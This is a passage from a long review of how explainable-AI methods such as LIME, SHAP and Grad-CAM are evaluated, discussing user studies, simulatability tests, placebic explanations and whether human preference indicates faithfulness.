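| Omission | 87% | 74% |
| Gradient | 85% | 79% |

All the methods clearly beat random highlighting, but the order of the best three differs between the two columns. With about 1,600 guesses per method on film reviews, a gap of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. The gradient method's five-point lead over omission on newsgroup posts is probably real, but the margin of error is wider than a simple calculation would give, because several guesses came from each worker and each text.

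Nguyen compared these guesses with automatic scores. One score, the switching point, is the share of a text's words that a program must delete, in the order the explanation ranks them, before the classifier's output changes. A lower share means the explanation ranked influential words nearer the top. For newsgroup posts, ordering the table's five rows by switching point gave the same ranking as ordering them by the crowd's accuracy. For film reviews, the two rankings were nearly the same.

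For individual texts the connection was much weaker. The correlation between an automatic score and the share of workers who guessed correctly varied with the kind of output but was never above 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. For one group of newsgroup posts the correlation was negative, with slightly worse guesses for explanations that had better scores. An automatic score may therefore identify the better method on average but be a poor predictor of whether a particular explanation will help its reader.

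A faithful explanation can fail to help people predict a classifier's output. In one example, the network classified an email from the atheism newsgroup as Christian, and the explanation highlighted words such as "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary". All of these words were more common in the Christianity newsgroup. But most of them suggest no particular topic to a lay reader, and the email was plainly about atheism, so workers guessed that the network had classified it as atheism.

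People can also guess correctly with hardly any help from the highlighted words. In a final experiment on film reviews, Nguyen replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones. When eight of the ten were random, accuracy fell from 94% to 74% for positive reviews that the network had classified correctly. Workers could still get many of these right just by reading the reviews. For positive reviews that the network had wrongly called negative, accuracy fell from 73% to 52%.

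### The same heat-map, first and last

Colin and colleagues' study of 1,150 people, described above, shows how much a ranking of methods can change between tasks. They tested six kinds of heat-map on three image problems. The first repeated Ribeiro and colleagues' husky and wolf test, but asked people to predict the classifier's outputs rather than say whether they trusted it. The second used leaves that only an expert could identify. The third used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the classifier had misclassified half of the photographs used.

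A score above 1 in the table means that people predicted the classifier better than those who saw no explanation.

| Heat-map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Photographs, half misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
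| Control that ignored the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image, ranked first on the dogs and last on the misclassified photographs. By the last session on the dogs, participants who had seen it predicted 84% of outputs correctly, compared with 63% for those without explanations. On the misclassified photographs, participants did no better with any method than without explanations, so the order in that column may be mostly due to chance.

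Grad-CAM may have worked well on the dog images because the classifier relied on one part of the image, the snow, and highlighting it tells people nearly everything they need to know. When a network confuses two similar objects, a heat-map can show that it relied on the object without showing which features it used. Colin and colleagues conclude that better heat-maps won't be enough and that people also need other kinds of information.

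The paper names SmoothGrad as the most useful method overall. A plain average of the three columns would put Grad-CAM slightly ahead, at 1.11 to 1.09, because of its large lead on the dogs. Someone who cares most about finding biased backgrounds would therefore choose Grad-CAM, while someone who also wants reasonable results on leaves would choose SmoothGrad.

Unlike Nguyen, Colin and colleagues found that automatic measures of faithfulness did not predict which heat-maps would help people, or when. Measures of how complicated a heat-map looked predicted failure better. The two studies used different data, methods and scores, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the link Nguyen found for text may not hold for images.

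The experiment in which people chose the correct output from four, each with its own explanation, poses another problem for rankings, because the researchers simplified some of the explanations to make the task manageable. Colin and colleagues object that a comparison should also test complexity, since a method that needs simplifying for an experiment would also need it in use. They also cite a study with artificial images, in which the researchers had planted the features that biased the classifier. People found those features no more often with any of the tested explanations than without one.

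### Why the order keeps changing

Recent studies haven't settled how these methods rank. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) introduces a version of SHAP that scores geometric shapes in an image, and compares it with Grad-CAM and two other versions of SHAP in a study of 43 people. In one half of the study, participants chose the new method's explanation as the best in 60.1% of trials. In the other half, they named the object in an image after seeing only the part that an explanation had kept.

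| Method | Named the object correctly |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| SHAP-BPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

Grad-CAM received at most 15.3% of the preferences but ranked first on the naming task. Its two-point lead over MorphoSHAP is too small to separate the two methods with 976 trials. The correct answer in the naming task was the object in the photograph, so a method that leaves more of a dog visible makes the dog easier to name, whether or not the classifier used that part of the picture. Neither the preference task nor the naming task asked people to predict what the classifier would do.

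A similar split appears in work on explanation by example. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) develops a better way to choose examples for people without training, but reports that a gap remains between the quality of the explanations and how much people trust them.

The order changes partly because how well these methods work depends on the kind of input. LIME and SHAP score the parts of an input, which helps if the parts mean something by themselves. This is true of the word "terrific" but not of a tenth of a second of an ECG. Example-based explanations help only if people can see what two inputs have in common.

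The same method can also produce many different explanations. Raising LIME's number of altered copies from 500 to 5,000 improved guesses about film reviews by five percentage points, more than the gap between LIME and either of the methods that scored closest to it. Jeyakumar and colleagues used one version of SHAP for text and another for everything else, choosing whichever seemed to give the best explanations. When SHAP does worse in a comparison, the cause may be the version, the settings or how the researchers displayed the result.

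Even with perfect settings, the methods would explain different things. For the patient with a fever and a cough, SHAP divides the score among the symptoms, a very local LIME fit describes what happens if one symptom goes away, and an anchor lists the symptoms that guarantee the result. SHAP will work best for people who have to assign credit, and LIME for people who have to predict the effect of a cure. Some tasks may need none of these methods. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) reports that explanations from LIME and SHAP were among those that failed to help fraud analysts.

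## Do people's ratings match what an explanation helps them do?

People can rate an explanation in a few seconds, but finding out whether it helps them requires a test. If ratings predicted test results, researchers could skip many of these tests. Several studies have measured both in the same experiment, and ratings have generally predicted test results poorly, though some of the studies were too small to rule out a useful connection.

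### Five methods, tested and rated

Hase and Bansal's before-and-after tests, described earlier, compared five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchors, Decision Boundary, Prototype and Composite. Decision Boundary lists a series of edits to the input that ends in a different output. Prototype shows the stored example most similar to the input and the words or features that contribute most to the similarity. Composite gives people the other four together. Students predicted a classifier's outputs for either film reviews or census-style records, which were classified by whether the person earned more than $50,000. The table combines the students' predictions for new inputs and for edited ones.

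| Method | Film reviews: change in accuracy (points) | Film reviews: average rating out of 7 | Income records: change in accuracy (points) | Income records: average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | 4.8 | +11.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | 3.9 | +5.0 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | 4.5 | +1.7 | 4.2 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | 3.9 | +5.3 | 4.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 | 4.5 | +0.3 | 5.1 |

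Only LIME's gain on the income records is statistically significant. Hase and Bansal also divided the same answers by type of test. Prototype explanations raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students predicted the outputs for edited inputs. When students predicted the outputs for new inputs, the explanations lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, well within the margin of error. LIME's gain and the 9.5-point gain are the only significant results in 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach significance by chance alone, so both are uncertain. The Prototype method also needs its own neural network, so students who used it were predicting a different classifier from those who used LIME.

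Students gave LIME the highest average rating on both the income records and the film reviews. It improved their predictions most on the income records, but by only one point on the film reviews. The Composite had the second-highest rating on both, apparently because students liked having four explanations to read, but it didn't clearly improve their predictions on either.

One of the film reviews suggests how an explanation can seem clear but not help people predict the network's output. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor for that output was the word "bittersweet". The edited review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changed words, and the network classified it as negative. A student could reasonably find the anchor a clear reason for the first output, but it didn't apply to the edited review,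 which no longer contained that word. After seeing explanations from the various methods, students got 7 of 13 predictions right for this item.

Hase and Bansal checked whether students who rated an explanation more highly were more likely to predict the output for the edited input correctly. Moving from a rating of 4 to a rating of 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points on film reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on income records. They found no evidence that ratings predict success, but they note that this doesn't rule out a connection. The upper limits would allow quite a strong one. At five points per step, students would be right about 15 percentage points more often after an explanation they rated 6 than after one they rated 3, which is more than any method's average gain.

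The analysis also compares ratings with whether the student's final answer was right, not with whether the explanation changed that answer. Some edited inputs are easy to predict without help, so students get these right whatever the explanation's quality. This would hide part of any real link between the ratings and how much the explanations helped.

### Preferences that changed with the task

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments with the same photographs of meals. A simulated AI predicted whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had detected.

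In the first experiment, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people made the decision themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, which was of one kind for half the meals and the other kind for the other half. The remaining people saw the recommendation alone or had no help from the AI.

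| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: preferred this explanation | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding for themselves: preferred this explanation | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding for themselves: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding for themselves: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed when the task changed. In the decision task, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught more of the AI's mistakes, by 15 percentage points, when they saw similar meals. This was the only clear difference in performance between the two explanations. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists, because the AI was usually right. When the AI's recommendation was correct, people did three points better with ingredient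 lists, but that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, ingredient lists would be the better choice for any AI that is wrong less than about one time in six.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that simplified tasks and preferences can both mislead, but their results only partly fit that conclusion. People who only predicted the AI's output preferred explanations that showed similar meals, and these explanations helped a second group catch the AI's errors in a decision task. The second group preferred the other explanation, so only the first group's preference would have led a designer to the safer one. The simplified task misled only in its performance scores, which were tied for the two explanations. With only two explanations to choose from, the match between the first group's preference and the second group's performance could easily be a coincidence.

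The researchers suggest that effort explains the reversal. People predicting the AI's answer have to study the explanation, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. People deciding for themselves can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. They may also think the AI is more competent because its explanation looks demanding. But the researchers measured mental demand only in the prediction experiment, so this remains a conjecture. They also asked 11 people to make the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people in the prediction experiment had. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations, but the difference could equally be because most of them were graduate students rather than crowdworkers.

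*Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024) found a similar mismatch in recommender systems, which suggest items to users. People thought the most effective and persuasive explanations were those that compared a recommendation with things they had consumed before, but other styles did better on objective measures of both qualities.

### Explanations with nothing in them

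People may rate an explanation highly because of what it contains or just because they received one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took up this question from a 1978 psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues. A researcher approached people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had only a few pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

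Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. One version of the app gave no explanations. Another gave placebic ones, such as asking for the user's age, weight and height "because the algorithm takes them into account". The third explained that the algorithm needed these details to calculate figures such as the minimum calorie intake.

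Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten with placebic explanations and all ten with real ones. Eight of the ten people with placebic explanations also agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm's workings more understandable, although those explanations contained no information about how it worked. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without them did.

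With ten people per group, these differences are only suggestive. The study also had no correct answer to compare choices against, because salad was neither right nor wrong for the mother, so it can't show whether the real explanations led to better choices than the placebic ones. It is mainly useful as an argument for placebo controls. Suppose people rate a system 4.0 out of 7 without explanations, 5.3 with placebic explanations and 5.5 with a new method's explanations. Without the placebo condition, the new method would appear to add 1.5 points, although the content of its explanations accounts for only 0.2.

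In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier's explanations and asked them to judge its accuracy. People significantly underestimated the accuracy when the explanations made little sense to them. A heat-map that highlights the wrong part of a photograph looks like a mistake, whereas a placebic sentence sounds sensible even though it is empty. People may therefore give low ratings to explanations that look wrong but not to those that are merely empty.

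### Learning chess, and when to claim a pension

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, compared placebic and informative explanations by what people learned from them. Crowdworkers practised on up to ten chess puzzles about forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. They then solved up to five test puzzles alone. During practice, an AI assistant recommended the right move after each mistake. One group got only the recommendation. A second also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations, and the study had no classifier, so they scored answers against the puzzles' solutions.

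Each puzzle was scored as 1/√(moves × seconds), so people scored higher by making fewer mistakes and working faster. Each puzzle took two correct moves. The informative group averaged 0.129 on the test, the score for a perfect solution in 30 seconds. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, equivalent to 41 seconds, and the placebic group averaged 0.102, equivalent to 48 seconds. The informative group scored significantly higher than the placebic group, but not significantly higher than the group without explanations.

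In the survey afterwards, the three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the assistant, or in how much they thought the explanations had helped. The survey alone would have given no reason to choose the informative explanations.

However, the performance result is less reliable than it looks. The researchers removed test attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This excluded 12 of the 37 people in the informative group but only 6 of the 31 in the placebic group. If those 12 were mostly weak players, removing them raised the informative group's average. The survey also covered 96 people, while the final test scores came from only 70, so the ratings and scores come from partly different groups of people.

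*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a larger study by the same researchers, with 189 people and no such exclusions reported. Participants chose the best ages for people to start claiming a US Social Security pension, and an online calculator supplied the right answers. A placebic explanation might repeat that the best age depends on income and lifespan, while an informative one might explain that someone who will live a long time should claim later and receive larger monthly payments. On the test, people who had practised with informative explanations were wrong by 2.5 years on average, compared with 2.9 for those without explanations and just over 3 for the placebic group. Informative explanations again clearly beat placebic ones. People who had practised with them also earned significantly larger bonuses than those without explanations, though the difference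 in average error between these two groups was not significant.

Finding no significant difference between two ratings doesn't prove that they are equal, so this time Shymanski and colleagues also tested whether the ratings were equivalent, meaning less than half a point apart on a seven-point scale. Ratings of satisfaction with the AI assistant narrowly passed this test, but ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not. People rated the informative explanations as more helpful by 0.3 standard deviations, but the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

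Some ratings did track participants' performance. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice (a correlation of −0.39 with error) and thought the explanations had helped more (−0.32). But participants saw their error and bonus after every test scenario, before they filled in the survey, so a good score may have led them to think well of the explanations. The survey also asked whether the practice had prepared them well for the test, which is hard to answer without thinking of one's results. Their satisfaction with the assistant was not clearly related to their performance.

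### Fraud analysts, twice

The two fraud studies introduced earlier collected both kinds of measure from professionals doing their usual work. *How can I choose an explainer?* used three analysts and a sample of payments, half of them fraudulent, to compare LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another feature-attribution method. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest scores in the same layout, so that the analysts would judge the content and not the design.

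*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML* tested the same three analysts on payments they hadn't seen before. It kept fraud at its real rate of 15% and let the analysts pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they would at work. It added two placebo conditions, in which the explanation listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

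| Shown with the payment data | First study: accuracy | First study: seconds per payment | Follow-up: accuracy | Follow-up: seconds per payment | Follow-up: sure of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62% | 60 | 77% | 79 | 12% |
| Risk score | 51% | 45 | 82% | 51 | 24% |
| Score and SHAP | 60% | 46 | 82% | 67 | 27% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 | 81% | 66 | 33% |
| Score and LIME | 59% | 50 | 83% | 58 | 36% |
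| Score and random features | not tested | not tested | 83% | 56 | similar to score alone |
| Score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81% | 62 | similar to score alone |

The accuracy figures from the two studies aren't comparable. An analyst who approved every payment would be right half the time in the first study and about 85% of the time in the follow-up, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. Approving everything would still be a terrible policy, so the follow-up used a measure based on money:

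Percent dollar regret = money lost through wrong decisions / money available from perfect decisions

The researchers assumed that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the payment, counting penalties and the further fraud it attracts. They assumed that refusing an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value, because the retailer may lose the sale and sometimes the customer, and that approving an honest payment is worth four times its value, including future purchases. If 100 payments are worth $100 each and 15 are fraudulent, approving all of them loses 15 × $300 = $4,500 out of a possible 85 × $400 = $34,000, a regret of 13%. The analysts' regret ranged from 9% to 12%, and no explanation reduced it significantly compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter did make the analysts significantly slower.

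In the first study, the risk score lowered accuracy by 11 points, and explanations seemed to recover most of the loss. In the second, the score raised accuracy by almost six points and explanations added nothing. The second study describes the first study's accuracy gain from explanations as significant, but the first study reports that the gain over the score alone was not. So neither study provides good evidence that explanations improved accuracy, and the main difference between their results is the effect of the score.

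It isn't clear which design change was responsible. The unrealistic share of fraud in the first study is a plausible cause, because analysts who expect most payments to be legitimate will miss many frauds in a sample where half the payments are fraudulent. But the follow-up also changed several other things, and the analysts had already taken part in a similar experiment.

The analysts' opinions also changed between the two studies. In the first, they liked LIME least and gave TreeInterpreter the most favourable answers. Their accuracy was lowest with TreeInterpreter, though not significantly. They also decided fastest with it, and one of the questions was whether the explanation had helped them decide faster. In the follow-up, the same analysts were most often sure of their decisions with LIME and most often rated the available information as high quality. LIME also had the highest regret,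 11.6% against 8.9% for the score alone, although that difference could be due to chance. The explanation conditions ran one after another, starting with SHAP, so the analysts' growing confidence may partly reflect practice.

The placebo conditions produced the reverse of the chess result. The analysts were less confident with random or irrelevant features than with real explanations, and they rated the information much lower, even below the payment data alone. Yet their decisions were about as good, probably because they had learned to ignore explanations altogether. When people ignore an explanation, their performance can't show whether it contained anything useful.

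### Does it matter whether people like an explanation?

One reply to these studies is that an explanation can only help people who read it, and people may skip one they dislike. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people pay attention to an AI's explanations. Suppose one explanation improves decisions by ten percentage points when people read it, but only 30% do, while another improves them by four points and 90% read it. The average gains are 3 and 3.6 points, so the more popular explanation helps more in practice, although the other would do better in a test where everyone had to read the explanation.

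This is a good objection to simulation tests, because people can't complete them without studying the explanation. It is weaker against tests on real decisions, where people can ignore an explanation they dislike and the results reflect any benefit they lose by doing so. The fraud analysts could ignore the explanations, and even the ones they rated well had no measurable benefit.

The reply also depends on people carefully reading the explanations they like. They may instead take such an explanation as a reason to trust the system and stop checking. In the experiment with meals, people liked the ingredient lists more, and seeing the lists led them to accept more of the AI's wrong recommendations. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether they keep reading explanations they like. A retailer could test this by hiding each explanation behind a button for a few months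 and recording how often analysts opened it and what they then decided.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that satisfaction ratings can't replace a performance test, but it doesn't show that ratings are worthless. People seem to judge best what they can notice themselves, such as whether the listed features are irrelevant and, often, roughly how long a task took. This would fit the earlier finding that satisfaction with rule sets followed response time more than accuracy. People usually can't tell whether their answers were right unless someone tells them. In the pension study, where the screen showed people their errors, two of the three ratings followed performance. Researchers could make ratings more informative by showing people their results first, but they would have to measure performance to do that.

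## Should human preference count as evidence of faithfulness?

People's ratings are a poor guide to how much an explanation helps them, but researchers could still use preference as an easy test of faithfulness if people tend to prefer explanations that reflect how the model reached its output. Several researchers argue against this, and whether the test works depends largely on how often models reason the way people expect.

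### Judging a process that nobody can see

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they would have to know how the model reasoned, and anyone who knew that wouldn't need the explanation. Someone comparing two explanations can only judge which is closer to what a sensible model would do, which is a judgement of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore say that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgements of explanation quality.

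This claim is slightly too strong, because people can know something about a model without understanding it. The lender's staff know which four facts their network receives, so they could reject an explanation that mentions the applicant's age, which isn't one of them. But they would be relying on what they know about the network rather than on which explanation they prefer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to scoring explanations against reasons that people have marked in advance, such as a doctor's outline of a tumour on a scan. An explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, but the outline shows only which part of the scan the model should use. If a classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, a faithful heat-map would highlight the label and score zero for overlap with the outline.

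The practice is common all the same. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, point out that of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation in Nauta and colleagues' review, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most popular of twelve criteria.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show how badly such a score can go wrong. They trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits. Its score for each digit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so a pixel's exact contribution is its weight times its brightness. These explanations scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which measures how often the pixel with the largest contribution lies inside a box around the digit. They then changed the weights so that the top left pixel contributed most to the score for every digit. This raised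 all ten scores by the same amount, so the model's answers and its accuracy of 79.51% did not change. The Pointing Game result fell to 0%, although the explanations were still exact.

The corner pixel raises the scores for 7 and 1 equally, so it is arguably no reason to choose a 7 over a 1. But the Pointing Game would also give 0% to a faithful explanation of a model that did choose by the corner.

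### Methods that learn to please

In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) looks at what happens when researchers keep developing explanation methods to get better human ratings. Herman calls an explanation descriptive if it imitates the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the reader. A persuasive explanation in this sense needn't be dishonest; it could be a decision tree cut from 40 levels to ten so that someone can read it.

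A field can drift towards persuasive explanations without anyone intending it. If people give higher ratings to explanations that match their expectations, the methods that produce such explanations score better. Researchers then publish those results and build on those methods. When readers misunderstand the model, they may rate an explanation higher because it repeats their mistake. Herman's paper is an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how far this has happened.

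Herman suggests two remedies. One is to work in two steps, first producing the most accurate explanation that the format allows, which researchers can check by computation, and only then adapting it to readers. The other is to put readers' expectations into the formula that the explanation method optimises, so that designers can control how much they count. Herman's example of such a term is:

C × Σ (y_user(x) − y_expl(x))²

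Here y_user(x) is the output the reader expects for input x, and y_expl(x) is the output the explanation implies. C, between 0 and 1, measures how much readers trust their own judgement over the explanation. If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the sum is the number of disagreements.

Suppose the lender's staff expect the network to follow the income rule, when it actually follows the postcode rule. Over the 100 applicants, the income rule has ten mismatches with the network's decisions and none with what the staff expect, and the postcode rule has the reverse. If a designer adds Herman's term to the number of mismatches with the network, the penalty is 10 for the income rule and 10C for the postcode rule, so the designer chooses the postcode rule whenever C is below 1. A designer who goes only by the staff's approval ignores mismatches with the network and chooses the income rule.

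### Plausible explanations for wrong outputs

Jin and colleagues recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods, even when the methods are reasonably faithful. They worry mainly about "misleading explanations", meaning plausible explanations for wrong outputs. Suppose a classifier bases its prediction on the tumour but gets the grade wrong. A heat-map that covers the tumour is both faithful and plausible, but it may still lead a doctor to accept the wrong grade. This objection differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's because the standard is the patient's true diagnosis rather than the model's reasoning.

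Jin and colleagues' evidence comes partly from 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded the tumours in 25 brain scans as high or low. The surgeons gave a first opinion, saw a classifier's grade with a heat-map, and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.5 when their final grade agreed with the classifier's and 3.8 when it didn't. Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible explanations make doctors more willing to accept an output. However, surgeons who had already reached the same grade as the classifier may have liked the heat-map for that reason, and the analysis adjusted only for how difficult each scan was.

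Jin and colleagues also compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans and found that those with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. This is unsurprising, since a method that puts more of its highlighting on the tumour will usually do so even when the classifier is wrong. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and the researchers acknowledge that the pattern might not hold among equally faithful methods.

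They prove a related result about people who work with a classifier. Suppose a doctor accepts the classifier's output with probability a and otherwise uses her own judgement. If her acceptance has nothing to do with whether the output is right, then:

Team accuracy = a × classifier's accuracy + (1 − a) × doctor's accuracy

If the doctor accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate, the team's accuracy is a weighted average of hers and the classifier's, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. For example, if the classifier is right 90% of the time, the doctor 80%, and she accepts 95% of its outputs, the team is right 89.5% of the time. The team can do better than the classifier only if she is more likely to accept right outputs than wrong ones. If she accepted 95% of the right outputs but only 40% of the wrong ones, and was still right in 80% of the cases she decided herself, the team's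 accuracy would be 93.9%. Explanations can help her tell right outputs from wrong ones if they look less convincing when the classifier is wrong, but a method that makes every explanation more plausible may remove that warning.

Even an explanation that helps in this way may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the classifier made its predictions.

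### The case for asking people

One argument for human judgement is that an explanation fails at its purpose if nobody can use it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, includes plausibility among its criteria because plausible explanations are easier for people to accept and interpret.

Jin and colleagues reply that people can understand an implausible explanation if it contains enough information. In their example, a classifier recognises bees by the flowers around them. A heat map over the petals is puzzling by itself, but a caption describing the flowers lets readers see that the classifier relies on them and why that is a bad idea. The need for usable explanations is therefore a good reason to test comprehension, but a weaker one to trust preference.

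A second argument is that the automatic alternatives are unreliable. In a research seminar talk, *Why are so many studies measuring XAI wrong?*, Stumpf complained that researchers describe and measure technical qualities such as fidelity in different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg also concede that existing tests of faithfulness are often inconsistent with each other.

A faithful explanation can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. For example, two applicants with no missed payments could both be approved under the lender's three rules from earlier. One earns £30,100 and has been in her job for four years and eleven months, so she qualifies under the income rule. The other earns £29,900 and has been in his job for five years and one month, so he qualifies under the job rule. Their details are almost the same, but the reasons for approval differ. Faithful explanations would pass an erasure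 test, because deleting her income or his time in the job would reverse the decision. They would fail a stability test, which requires similar explanations for similar inputs with the same output.

Erasure tests also have problems. Wang and Wang deleted pixels from photographs in Grad-CAM's order of importance (the heat-map method described earlier), and then in random order. The classifier's accuracy fell faster with the random order, so by this test random scores were the better explanation. One possible reason is that scattered holes damage the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's order removes one region at a time. Such results are a good reason to distrust a single automatic score, but they don't make human preference more informative about the model.

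The third argument does bear on faithfulness. Most classifiers learn from human labels, and some learn to use the same features people do. For these models, the faithful explanation is also the plausible one. Wang and Wang accept this but point out that a faithful explanation will score poorly on plausibility when the model's own reasoning is implausible.

### What preference would pick

Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose people choose between a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one. They choose the faithful one 80% of the time when the model reasons as expected, but only 20% of the time when it uses a shortcut, such as snow in a photograph of a wolf. If the model reasons as expected in 70 cases out of 100, the choices come out like this:

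| | Reasons as expected | Uses a shortcut | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose the faithful explanation | 56 | 6 | 62 |
| People choose the unfaithful explanation | 14 | 24 | 38 |

People prefer the faithful explanation 62% of the time, which is better than chance, but only 20% of the time when the model is flawed. Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons to ask for explanations, and an auditor who relied on the preferred ones would miss 24 of the 30 shortcuts.

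The overall figure also depends on the mix of cases. If q is the share of cases in which the model reasons as expected, preference is right 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) of the time. That is 74% when q is 0.9, 50% when q is 0.5 and 38% when q is 0.3. A study of classifiers that usually reason as expected could therefore find that people prefer faithful explanations, but that finding might not hold for another classifier.

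In this example, people choose the more plausible explanation 80% of the time, whichever way the model reasons, so they aren't detecting faithfulness. A researcher who always picked the plausible explanation without asking anyone would be right in 70% of cases, compared with 62% for the participants. Of the 80 plausible explanations that people chose, 56 were faithful. That is also 70%, the rate the researcher assumed at the start, so the choices added no information about faithfulness.

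Jin and colleagues make a more formal version of this point. Plausibility and faithfulness scores both depend on the explanation, but plausibility also depends on what people expect, and faithfulness on the model. They argue that once the explanation is known, the plausibility score gives no information about the faithfulness score. Their conclusion that plausibility can't indicate faithfulness is too strong. In the example, a plausible explanation is faithful 70% of the time and an implausible one 30% of the time, because the model usually learned what people would have expected it to learn. But this is a fact about the models, and researchers would have to establish it without relying on which explanations people like.

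Real people may do better than the 20% assumed here. A strange explanation can make them suspect the model, as it did for most of the students who saw snow highlighted in the wolf classifier's explanations. If people chose the faithful explanation in half of the shortcut cases, the overall figure would rise to 71%. However, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes in its survey of earlier work that an unreasonable explanation may mean that either the model or the explanation method is flawed.

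In an extreme case, Wang and Wang altered photographs so slightly that people couldn't see the changes, but an untrained neural network then classified 99.96% of them correctly. Grad-CAM's heat-maps for this network looked much less sensible than those for a trained one. They may have looked odd because the network classified the photographs in an odd way, though a viewer would probably blame Grad-CAM.

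### Does predicting the model avoid the problem?

Simulatability tests score participants' predictions against the model's outputs, so whether participants like the explanation doesn't count towards the score. But researchers disagree about which quality such a test measures. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss it as a way to measure fidelity when an explanation can't produce outputs by itself and people have to turn it into predictions. Two surveys, *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), classify counterfactual simulation under plausibility instead. The scoring method supports Jacovi and Goldberg's classification, because participants who find an explanation convincing still score lower if it leads them to the wrong prediction.

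The objection about taste therefore doesn't apply to simulatability, but simulatability has the same weakness as fidelity. People can predict correctly for the wrong reason, as those who followed the income rule did. Edited inputs expose that mistake, but they miss any that the edits don't test. Suppose the explanation is that the network approves people in the northern district, when it actually approves every postcode that begins with N. As long as all northern postcodes begin with N and no southern ones do, no test on real addresses can distinguish the two rules. The explanation leads to a wrong prediction only when a new estate in the south gets an N postcode.

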